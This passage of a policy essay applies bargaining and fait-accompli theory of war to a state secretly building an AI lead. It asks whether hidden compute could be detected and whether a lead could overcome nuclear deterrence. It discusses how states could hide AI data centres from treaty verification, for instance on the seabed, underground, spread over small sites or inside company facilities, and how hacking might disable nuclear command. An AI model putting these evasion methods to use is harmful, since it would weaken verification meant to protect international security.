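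Altman also considers a fifth explanation, domestic politics, which could matter on both sides. A government that agrees to give up territory has to defend that decision at home, whereas one that loses territory overnight can blame the state that took it. The challenger's leader may win more admiration by seizing territory than by gaining it through diplomacy. Nearly all of these explanations predict many seizures and few cessions, so Altman's count of each cannot show which are right. The cluster before 1945 is some evidence for the explanation about victims who wait for proof.

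### Rising states and promises about the future

Fearon also considers a case where the balance of power shifts because the challenger is growing stronger. Here the challenger is the one that can't make a credible promise. In his model, it can revise the division of the land every year, so once it is stronger it will demand more, whatever it promises today.

The condition for war is surprisingly easy to meet. Suppose the challenger's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.6 next year and stay there, and the defender values each year at nine-tenths of the one before. Even if the challenger concedes the whole stake this year, the defender does better by attacking now, unless the war would cost it more than four times what the stake is worth in a year. The condition is this easy to meet partly because Fearon lets the challenger make all the demands, so each year it demands enough to leave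 the defender no better off than if they fought.

A war of this kind is preventive, and it can start even if neither side is mistaken about anything. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion later. His example is Germany before 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise. He thinks this logic made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, but not that it produced the war alone.

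The same problem can make small concessions dangerous when the land is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because the Finns feared he would use them to press for more. They had a recent precedent in Czechoslovakia, where Germany took more territory after being granted the Sudetenland. *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Hastey, 2020) counts that further seizure as a fait accompli.

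In his dissertation, which concentrates on the rising state, Hastey added a fait accompli to a model of shifting power. He concluded that any shift in power can trigger a fait accompli, provided that the rising state is dissatisfied and can take what it wants without losing too much. Power transition theory, by contrast, predicts a challenge only when the rising state approaches parity with the declining one. In Hastey's reading, bargaining models of war predict that the rising state will keep waiting until it would gain more by acting than by waiting longer. He also concluded that preventive war is likelier than earlier models had predicted.

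In the invented example, a small shift in power could be enough to prompt a seizure. A challenger that already holds 0.6, the most the defender will tolerate, has no reason to seize more. If its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the defender will tolerate 0.7, so the challenger can gain 0.1 by a landing. The landing is worth making if its losses are 0.05, but if they were 0.15, the challenger would wait. The defender may still fight if the challenger has misjudged how much it will tolerate, and Hastey points out that a state that has publicly committed troops finds it harder to back down. A declining state that expects one seizure after another also has more reason to fight early.

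Hastey tested the argument on China's maritime disputes. China was involved in an average of three conflictual incidents a year in the South China Sea in the early 2000s, and in about twenty by 2009. It later built islands on disputed reefs there and put military installations on them. It has not tried to seize the Senkaku or Diaoyu islands in the East China Sea, which it disputes with Japan. Hastey attributes the difference to China's growing ability to project power southward and its expectation that acting against Japan would have worse consequences. The comparison is useful because the same government faced both disputes at the same time, but it covers only two cases and one rising state, and Hastey has to infer what consequences Chinese officials expected from a seizure. He returned to both cases in a later book, *China, Faits Accomplis and the Contest for East Asia*.

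### What carries over to a hidden AI project

Several of these explanations do not fit a secret project. A state that is secretly training a model demands nothing from the laggard, so Altman's points about unconvincing threats, threats that betray weakness, and victims who wait for proof do not apply. A secret project also wins a country's leader no admiration at home. Hastey's theory does not depend on concealment. It may help predict whether a country that had openly pulled ahead in AI would use its advantage to occupy a reef, but it does not explain why the country would hide its research.

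The explanations that carry over to AI are Tarar's two and Altman's point about surprise, all of which depend on surprise or private information. Just as a warned defender could send a garrison, a warned laggard could speed up its own research, steal the model's weights or sabotage the data centres. Both sides might prefer an agreement to a race that ends in sabotage. But to negotiate one, the leader would have to convince the laggard that it was far ahead, and the evidence would help the laggard decide what to steal or attack. The laggard could promise not to use the evidence that way, but it would have the same difficulty making its promise credible as a defender that promised not to send a garrison.

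Uncertainty would also make a bargain harder to reach. A laggard that thought a decisive breakthrough unlikely would offer the leader little in return for restraint, just as the defender in the example offered only 0.1 when the landing was in fact cheap. The leader could insist that a breakthrough was close, but the laggard would have little reason to believe it, because a leader that was merely hoping for one could say the same.

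This reasoning gives the leader a motive for secrecy only to the extent that a warning would help the laggard. If the laggard could do little even when warned, the leader could negotiate openly without losing much. The motive is strongest when the laggard has good spies and saboteurs, but those spies also make the secret harder to keep.

A leader whose hidden capability could disarm the laggard would not have to stop at 0.6, as the challenger does in the example. Fearon illustrates this situation with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust the other's promise, and repeated cooperation cannot build trust because the one who is cheated may not be alive to retaliate. In his model, no peaceful division can hold if striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than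 the two sides' combined costs of war, which are 0.2 in this example.

Fearon doubts that many real crises meet this condition. He finds no sign that European leaders thought one side would want to attack regardless of how diplomacy went, even in July 1914, when they had extreme beliefs about the advantage of attacking first. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the bargaining range, which makes other problems harder to solve. Nobody has measured the advantage that a finished AI capability would give, so it is unclear whether AI would be an exception.

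A deal over AI would also be harder to keep than the concession of 0.25 in the example, because the land did not make the challenger stronger and a more capable AI system would. The laggard cannot credibly promise to ignore a warning, and the leader cannot credibly promise not to use its greater power later. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power connect preventive war, first-strike advantages and disputes over the sources of future strength, and a secretly built capability could involve all three at once.

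## Could an AI lead be built in secret?

Whether a leader could keep its project secret depends on what it wants to hide. It could hide the project's existence, or it could build openly but hide its progress, so that rivals misjudge how capable the system is. It could also hide its intent, so that even rivals who know about the project and its progress might not know whether it wants a better product or a decisive strategic advantage.

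### Chips, buildings and electricity

Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on the same few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used in production (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). The paper is about enforcing an AI treaty, but an intelligence agency could use some of the same methods without the other side's permission.

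Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research group that counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which is their approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. However, knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 per cent of the chips.

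Smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing from sales records. Epoch AI counted public allegations of diverted or missing chips totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, using Nvidia's H100 chip as a unit of computing power. That is equal to a quarter of the computing power that China is estimated to have imported legally or made itself. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI still considers it almost certain that the true total is higher, because most smuggling probably goes undetected.

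Large data centres are much easier to find than small ones, mainly because of their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the visible signs disappear as sites get smaller.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What a satellite would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual equipment for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
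| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Equipment also found on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor condensers | A 12-metre container with nothing distinctive about it |

The 10 MW threshold comes from one study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. The largest sites are far above the threshold. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Centers Ranked by Power Capacity* listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating site, at about 946 MW.

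Electricity records can help reveal a secret data centre because data centres draw a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But a foreign government would need the utility's cooperation or have to steal the records. Other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, also have steady loads. The United States has 137 known mines, some of which can draw up to 500 MW.

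A state could also generate the power itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. It also estimates that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for five years, the same computing would need only about 12 MW.

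Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state works to conceal it, though they think the upper end would be difficult. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), a seabed site could support a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Its heat would probably reveal it only in very shallow or calm water, so elsewhere searchers would have to use underwater microphones or spot the maintenance work. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and its builders could disguise the excavation as mining.

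Other evidence would come from suppliers, since a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a well-guarded hidden site, or training spread over many small clusters, could defeat many of these methods.

### What a data centre does not reveal

Even a rival that found every data center would not know what the computers inside were doing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause agreed between two AI powers. In the model, a developer divides its computing among serving customers, research to make its systems more capable, and safety research, which all run on the same chips. The speed of capability research grows with the square root of the computing used for it.

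If a developer serves fewer customers and raises the share of its computing used for capability research from 20 to 50 per cent, its researchers get 2.5 times as much computing and progress about 1.6 times as fast, but the building and its cooling towers look the same. Better AI also speeds up research without any new chips, which no satellite could detect. Gan assumes, for illustration, that once AI surpasses human scientists in every field, research on the same computing runs ten times as fast as it did when AI first automated machine-learning engineering.

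A rival also can't rely on public products to judge how advanced a lab's AI is. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI Publishes 722 Maths Papers Written by a Model It Has Not Released*. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so outsiders could confirm those results without access to the model. OpenAI said the others could contain errors. A rival could use the manuscripts to estimate the model's minimum mathematical ability, but not to find out when OpenAI had finished it or how good it was at hacking.

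A week earlier, Reuters had reported in *OpenAI Shelves New AI Model after Internal Safety Tests, WSJ Reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. A rival that looked only at released products would have missed this model, but could have learned about it from the news.

Governments can widen the gap too. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the most powerful model in the world when it went live on 9 June 2026. By that Friday it was offline, after a private letter from the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it. While a restriction like that lasts, foreign researchers cannot measure a model by using it.

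A laggard most needs to know how much of the leader's AI research is done by the models themselves, since an intelligence explosion would start there. Nearly all the public figures come from the developers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *Research Acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI claimed by its own measurements to have reached an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it. A developer might exaggerate such figures to impress investors or understate them to avoid alarming a government. If Anthropic had not published its figure, outsiders could not have worked it out from the company's data centres.

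### People, methods and weights

Developing training methods leaves the least physical evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents of computing power. Eight H100s fit in a single server. Testing an idea at full scale takes far more computing power, so a developer might hide the discovery of a better method more easily than the training run that uses it.

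Developers used to publish much of this information. In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data, and in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which describe how a model's abilities depend on its computing, data and architecture. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for companies to be that open again.

People can still carry methods out of a company. The Cipher Brief describes the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged with economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He founded an AI start-up without telling Google. In December 2023, Google detected unauthorised uploads, and he resigned a week later, after booking a one-way ticket to Beijing. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge so that he appeared to be at work during long trips to China. Ding pleaded not guilty. Whatever the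 legal outcome, the footage shows that a large company may not know which country its staff are in.

Anyone who matters to frontier research might reveal a secret lead, but it is uncertain how many such people there are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites estimates from thousands to tens of millions, depending on whether they count only technical staff at the leading companies or every software engineer. Tens of thousands is a reasonable middle figure. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. A foreign analyst could learn from that letter, without hacking anything, that many insiders were worried. But if AI systems did most of the research, fewer people would need to know the secret, and resignations and interviews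 would reveal less.

A rival that stole a model's weights would learn more than it could from any other evidence, because it could run the model and measure what it can do. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) investigated the security of American data centres and AI developers. It concluded that all of the new US AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage, according to Perrigo's article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that besides hacking, China acquires American technology by buying compiled data from vendors and intercepting data in transit around the world.

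AI 2027's *Security Forecast* grades developers by whether they would have a 95 per cent chance of withstanding an attempt to steal their weights in under two months. Larger models are harder to steal because their files take longer to copy out unnoticed. A thief also learns only what the leader had at the time of the theft. If the leader's research is speeding up, a copy stolen in spring may be a poor guide to what it has by autumn.

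A chip shortage would also limit what a laggard could do with stolen weights. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a political body that favours tighter export controls, attributes China's lagging models partly to weaker chips and dependence on foreign cloud computing. A laggard without enough chips might know exactly how far behind it was and still be unable to catch up.

### How far behind are rivals?

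A laggard can gain ground without stealing anything, because ideas spread through publications, staff and released models, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Gan's model assumes that the laggard starts six months behind, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and that it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. To fit both assumptions, the model has to attribute 81 per cent of the laggard's initial progress to knowledge that spreads from the leader. If this is even roughly right, hiding methods would do more to preserve a lead than hiding buildings.

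Comparing public models would also understate a hidden lead. Suppose a laggard's best model matches one that the leader released six months ago, after using it in-house for four months. If the leader still holds its models back for four months, the laggard is ten months behind the leader's best system. The leader could widen this hidden gap without changing the public comparison by keeping its models in-house for longer.

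### What developers have to disclose

Some laws now cover models that a company uses only internally. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot request these summaries, so a foreign government would have to steal them to read them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law.

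The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models that a developer places on the European market. Its preamble exempts a model used purely for internal processes, unless the model is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. The act does not cover AI used exclusively for military or national-security purposes.

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which the government can test a powerful new model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. A company that kept its best model in-house might never plan such a release. America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* proposes extending disclosure to any system at least as capable as the company's current best, whatever its stage of development. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing AI models used inside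 companies, suggests that companies could give the government information about these systems in exchange for energy and better security.

Under these rules and proposals, information would mostly go to the leader's own government, not its rivals. The reports could still make secrecy harder, because each one creates another copy of the information that a rival could steal. But a government that took part in a secret project could exempt the project from its rules.

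### How likely is a hidden project to be found?

Researchers disagree about whether a large project could stay hidden. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls secrecy "likely impossible given the scale required", and MAIM also depends on states being able to see one another's projects. This reasoning applies to a project that needs hundreds of megawatts in one place.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly, assumes that the two governments could track 98.5 per cent of chips and that untrackable computing would not become feasible for about ten years, as summarised in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The remaining 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. Koopmanschap and Barten already consider a site with a third as many chips difficult to hide, so an operator would probably have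 to spread the chips over several sites.

What 300,000 hidden chips could achieve depends on how much extra computing speeds up research. Under Gan's square-root rule, a project with a hundredth of its rival's computing would run a tenth as fast, whereas it would run a hundredth as fast if speed rose in proportion to computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that nobody has publicly established how far computing limits frontier research. Gan's rule would make a small hidden project a much more serious rival, but the project would still fall behind an open one unless it had better methods or started with a better model.

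Others expect AI projects to become harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten note that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous capability, while better hardware fits the same computing into a smaller site. If the requirement halved every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, a project that needed 100,000 chips now would need about 6,000 after four years, too few for satellites to detect reliably. A commenter on *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, even expects researchers to find an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware.

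These views are partly about different dates. A project that needs a vast site today may not need one in ten years. But a small project would not automatically have a lead, because an open rival with a hundred times the computing power could use the same efficient methods. The hidden project would pull ahead only if its rivals lacked those methods, so it would have to keep them from leaking through theft or staff changing jobs, which is hard. The detection estimates are about finding chips and buildings, so they don't measure how likely a project is to keep its methods secret.

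### What a company and a government could hide

An AI company could build a secret lead by training a better model in a data centre that every analyst knows about and using it only in-house. It could hardly hide a large data centre, which needs permits, power contracts and suppliers, but it has little reason to try, since everyone expects an AI company to have them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a firm that would look suspicious if it claimed to be spending a billion dollars of computing on weather forecasts. An AI company needs no such cover story. Its weakness is security against foreign spies, who would be looking for this kind of model.

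A government could classify the work, vet the staff, imprison leakers, build on a military site with its own power supply, and keep foreign aircraft away. But it would have to get its chips from the same few manufacturers as everyone else and recruit from a limited pool of experts. If many well-known researchers left their companies at once and stopped publishing, that alone would be a clue. A new secret site would also take time to build, and the construction might reveal it.

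A government could avoid many of these problems by running its project inside a company's existing data centres. The buildings would already be known, and the researchers could keep their jobs. Satellite images could not distinguish the project from ordinary commercial research, so the best chance of detecting it would be through spies or insiders. The government could also use its power to punish leaks, but the arrangement would work only if it first fixed the company's security.

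Neither the United States nor China could easily prove its intent, even if it wanted to. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Katzke and Futerman noted at the end of that year that such ideas had not yet significantly influenced policy. A Chinese official reading the recommendation would have had to judge whether the US government planned to follow it.

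American observers of China face the same difficulty. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. Webster, however, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a military complex in Beijing might conceal a large AI data centre. He found no public evidence of one there, but added that a government committed to a covert programme would try to hide the evidence. Because this is true of any secret programme, a government worried about one could remain worried even if satellite images repeatedly showed no sign of it.

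## Would a secret lead be a finished, decisive capability?

A leader could plausibly hide how good its best model is, at least for a while. But the model gives the leader no power over a rival until people use it to design a weapon or tool, then test, produce, deploy and use the result. The capability is finished, in the sense that the rival can no longer prevent it, only near the end of that sequence.

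### From a better model to a usable weapon

These steps are much easier to hide when the leader's model designs software, such as a program that breaks into the rival's military networks, than when it designs hardware, such as undersea sensors that find the rival's missile submarines.

| Step | Program that breaks into networks | Sensors that find submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Happens inside a data centre | Starts in a data centre but needs measurements at sea |
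| Testing | On a copy of the rival's software | On the leader's own submarines, in waters that others watch |
| Production | Copying a file | Factories and ships, probably for years |
| Deployment | Planting the program in advance, with some risk of discovery | Laying sensors across an ocean and training crews |
| Use | The rival sees the effects, perhaps without knowing the cause | Disarms nobody without weapons that can sink every submarine at once |

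Design is the easiest step to hide. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists as an open question whether AI will make significant scientific discoveries in a data centre "with minimal observability". GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before others published the idea. But that discovery was mathematical, and a new submarine detector would have to work in seawater.

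Even software is hard to test, because the leader can't be sure that its copy of a rival's system matches what the rival runs. Secrecy also makes practice harder. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, warns that a weapon kept completely hidden is prone to underperform because its users never train with it under realistic conditions.

Hardware is most visible during production and deployment, as Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out in an interview with Rodriguez recorded in November 2025. Rivals would notice a state placing sensors throughout the ocean or building a huge missile defence, and would have time to respond. They might not notice if it used AI to get more information from the images and signals it already collects. Hacking, codebreaking and persuasion also need little besides software and the computers to run it. Forethought's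 *AI-Enabled Coups* predicts that self-improving AI will quickly surpass human experts in weapons design too, but the weapons would still have to be manufactured.

Military organisations are also slow to absorb new tools. Fearon, who set out the standard bargaining model, argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if AI produced a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people would still have to settle thousands of small questions about factories and production, and thousands more before the armed forces could fight with it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the effect of AI on the military depends mostly on this process of assimilation, and that an organisation that can't manage it can't benefit from the tools available to it.

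### The claim that months could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a decisive lead in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, which would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army, the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 troops killed and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 troops killed and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

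Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive. He thinks it plausible that after a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

His figures support the longer lead better than the shorter one. If military technology advanced ten years every calendar year, a leader would need two or three years to open a gap like the one in the Gulf War. Six months would give it only five years of progress. Gaining 20 years of progress in six months would require research to run 40 times as fast as it does now.

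Aschenbrenner reaches the shorter figure with a different argument. He suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be decisive by themselves, before anyone deploys them widely. They might hack and shut down older militaries, run limited drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader, or design new biological weapons. Only the hacking is purely software; somebody would have to make the drones and pathogens, though perhaps in quantities small enough to hide.

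The Gulf comparison also leaves out most of the steps between a model and a weapon. By 1991 the coalition had already built its guided munitions and stealth aircraft and trained people to use them. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence, with sensors that find submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. As evidence for missile defence, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 missiles, but if those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, about three would still have arrived.

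Both versions of the claim rely on an intelligence explosion to turn a small lead in AI into a large lead in technology. *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over a rival with today's systems, but doubts that it would do so over a rival only slightly behind. The leader would need to gain a very substantial lead quickly, while foreign governments could steal its models. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) accept that a small American lead might compound, but say it is "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is possible.

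### Has the acceleration begun?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress are "arguably" already visible, because AI coding agents have taken on a crucial role in AI engineering. Anthropic reports that Claude leads a growing share of its research, which fits this view, but AI doing more of the work doesn't necessarily mean the work is going faster.

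Outside measurements of the speed are less dramatic. METR, which tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, put the doubling time nearer four months. METR considers its tasks too short to measure the newest models reliably, so its data can't show whether progress sped up again during 2026.

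The best score on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose by about 16 points a year. On this measure, AI progress sped up around 2024 and has kept roughly the same pace since, even as AI systems took over more of the research.

These numbers don't fit an intelligence explosion fast enough to produce decades of progress in months, but one could have started without showing up in them yet. Benchmarks measure research only indirectly, through the models it produces, so a change in how a company did its research last summer may not show in its models until next year. A company could also delay the evidence by keeping its best models in-house.

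### Fearon's case against a disarming breakthrough

In his chapter *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, Fearon argues that even superintelligence would not let one country overpower a nuclear-armed rival. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against an American invasion. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a war between major powers. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

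To escape the auction, a leader would have to destroy the rival's nuclear forces before they could launch, or stop nearly every weapon the rival sent. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at the same time, and thousands of sensors, missiles and people would need to work as intended. Nobody could rehearse the strike against the real target, so the leader could not reliably estimate its chance of success, however good its AI was at analysis.

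If a hypothetical strike depended on 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, all of them would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. Planners would add backups, but they would still be guessing how reliable each untried step was.

The rival could also make the strike harder. It could use decoys to multiply the targets. Its commanders could choose launchers' routes by tossing coins in private, and no AI could predict the results without information it had no way to get. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, Fearon notes, the nuclear powers could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

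Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defence would be even harder to build. Some missiles and orbital weapons can change course unpredictably, and decoys would give the defence more objects to track. Even if the defence stopped every missile, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities along existing drug-trafficking routes, or release underwater drones near the leader's ports.

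He argues that states could protect their nuclear command equipment from hacking by isolating it more rigorously. They already keep much of it physically disconnected from outside networks. They could protect the radio links they can't remove by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. In an emergency, they could even load targets into missiles that need no contact after launch, though he acknowledges that this would be dangerous.

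In some scenarios, none of these measures would work. Fearon has no countermeasure to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, but he thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five most serious problems in that case. He objects more broadly that no policy could protect a country if people may imagine any capability the laws of physics allow. He concedes that AI might make a first strike slightly more effective, which could start a costly and risky arms race. But he concludes that an attacker would be unlikely to be highly confident of a successful first strike against a state whose forces are well arranged.

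An attacker would need to be very confident of success. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for a nuclear standoff that shows why. Ignoring fixed costs, a strike is worthwhile only if the probability of success times the value of victory exceeds the probability of failure times the damage from retaliation. If the damage from retaliation were a hundred times the value of victory, the attacker would have to be more than 99 per cent sure. The paper then assumes that this restraint disappears with AGI, because whoever got it first would dominate so completely that nobody could retaliate. Fearon disputes that assumption, and the steps needed to turn an AI model into a weapon are another reason to doubt it.

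### Cyber attack, speed and smaller gains

Hacking is the most serious challenge to Fearon's argument, because an attacker can keep nearly every step of it secret. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider it the most plausible way for AI to block retaliation. They argue that no AI-guided strike could reach a command bunker 700 metres underground, but that hackers might reach the digital networks between the bunker and the weapons. An isolated system is harder to enter, but a spy or a tampered component could still carry malicious code into it.

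Fearon replies that disabling communications would help only temporarily. The attacker would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival restored contact. Software that damaged the weapons might have a longer-lasting effect. In either case, the attacker could not test the software on the real system beforehand. A state that feared losing contact with its forces might also arrange for them to launch without new orders. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which Rendall and colleagues mention, is a precedent for automating that decision. Such an arrangement would make a disarming attack less likely to succeed but accidental nuclear war more likely.

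Fearon's countermeasures would also take time, and secrecy would deny the rival that time. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Pruet and colleagues note that formal construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines began in 2020 and should end in 2031. The navy plans to use the class until late in the century. They imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of the twelve planned submarines had made its first deployment.

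For Winter-Levy, the question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If the advantage came from better analysis of existing intelligence, the rival might not know it had anything to adapt to. Fearon's argument is weakest in this case, because many of his countermeasures assume someone has noticed the threat.

But the same delays would slow the leader down. Even with faster science, it would still have to install sensors on the seabed and build enough weapons to destroy everything it found. Many of the rival's countermeasures are also cheap. It could cover roads with netting, build fake launchers, drive the real ones faster, or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. A cautious government might take some of these steps without any evidence of a breakthrough, and the leader couldn't be certain that its AI had seen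 through them all. According to Winter-Levy, a single missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so overlooking one submarine could make the attack a disaster.

Two past cases also suggest that an advantage doesn't automatically turn into control. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union but never used them to disarm its rival. It also had far superior technology in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and it lost both wars. Neither case involved anything like superintelligence, but the political and institutional limits present in both would still apply to its use.

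A country with an AI lead can also benefit without disarming its rivals. A government probably wouldn't risk its own cities over a small reef or a large market, so nuclear weapons probably don't protect them. Fearon accepts that the first armed forces to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, much as Azerbaijan's early lead in drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But he guesses that AI would eventually favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. An AI advantage in seizing land might therefore last only until the defending country caught up.

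A state with a secret lead could also try political subversion. Fearon expects AI to make influence campaigns more effective, but thinks they would probably cause more scepticism and division rather than make a population believe whatever the leading state wants. Division alone might satisfy a government that wanted a distracted rival, but it would be a poor way to obtain a specific concession, since nobody could predict what a divided country would do.

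### Whether to conceal or reveal the weapon

To coerce a rival with a hidden capability, the leader has to show the rival that it has one. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* (winter 2019/20) examines the choice between hiding and revealing military capabilities that depend on a weakness the adversary doesn't know about. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), on the *International Security* podcast, Austin Long explained that such a capability can lose all its value once the adversary finds and repairs the weakness. Repairing a software flaw may take only a few lines of code.

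Green and Long argue that the choice depends on whether the state has other ways to do the same job and how quickly the adversary could fix the weakness.

| | Adversary can fix the weakness quickly | Adversary needs a long time |
|---|---|---|
| State has other ways to do the job | Depends on the case | Reveal |
| State has no other way | Conceal | Depends on the case |

The idea has been tested on American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s this ability gave the United States a unique warning of Soviet plans for war. The Americans guarded it closely because the Soviets could have countered it fairly easily. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, revealed it to the Soviets, who built longer-range missiles that let their submarines stay near home under the protection of Soviet forces. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its ability to find the submarines,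 and American admirals discussed it in public because they were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter ones. A former official said the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain of American military and industrial power that was too high to climb.

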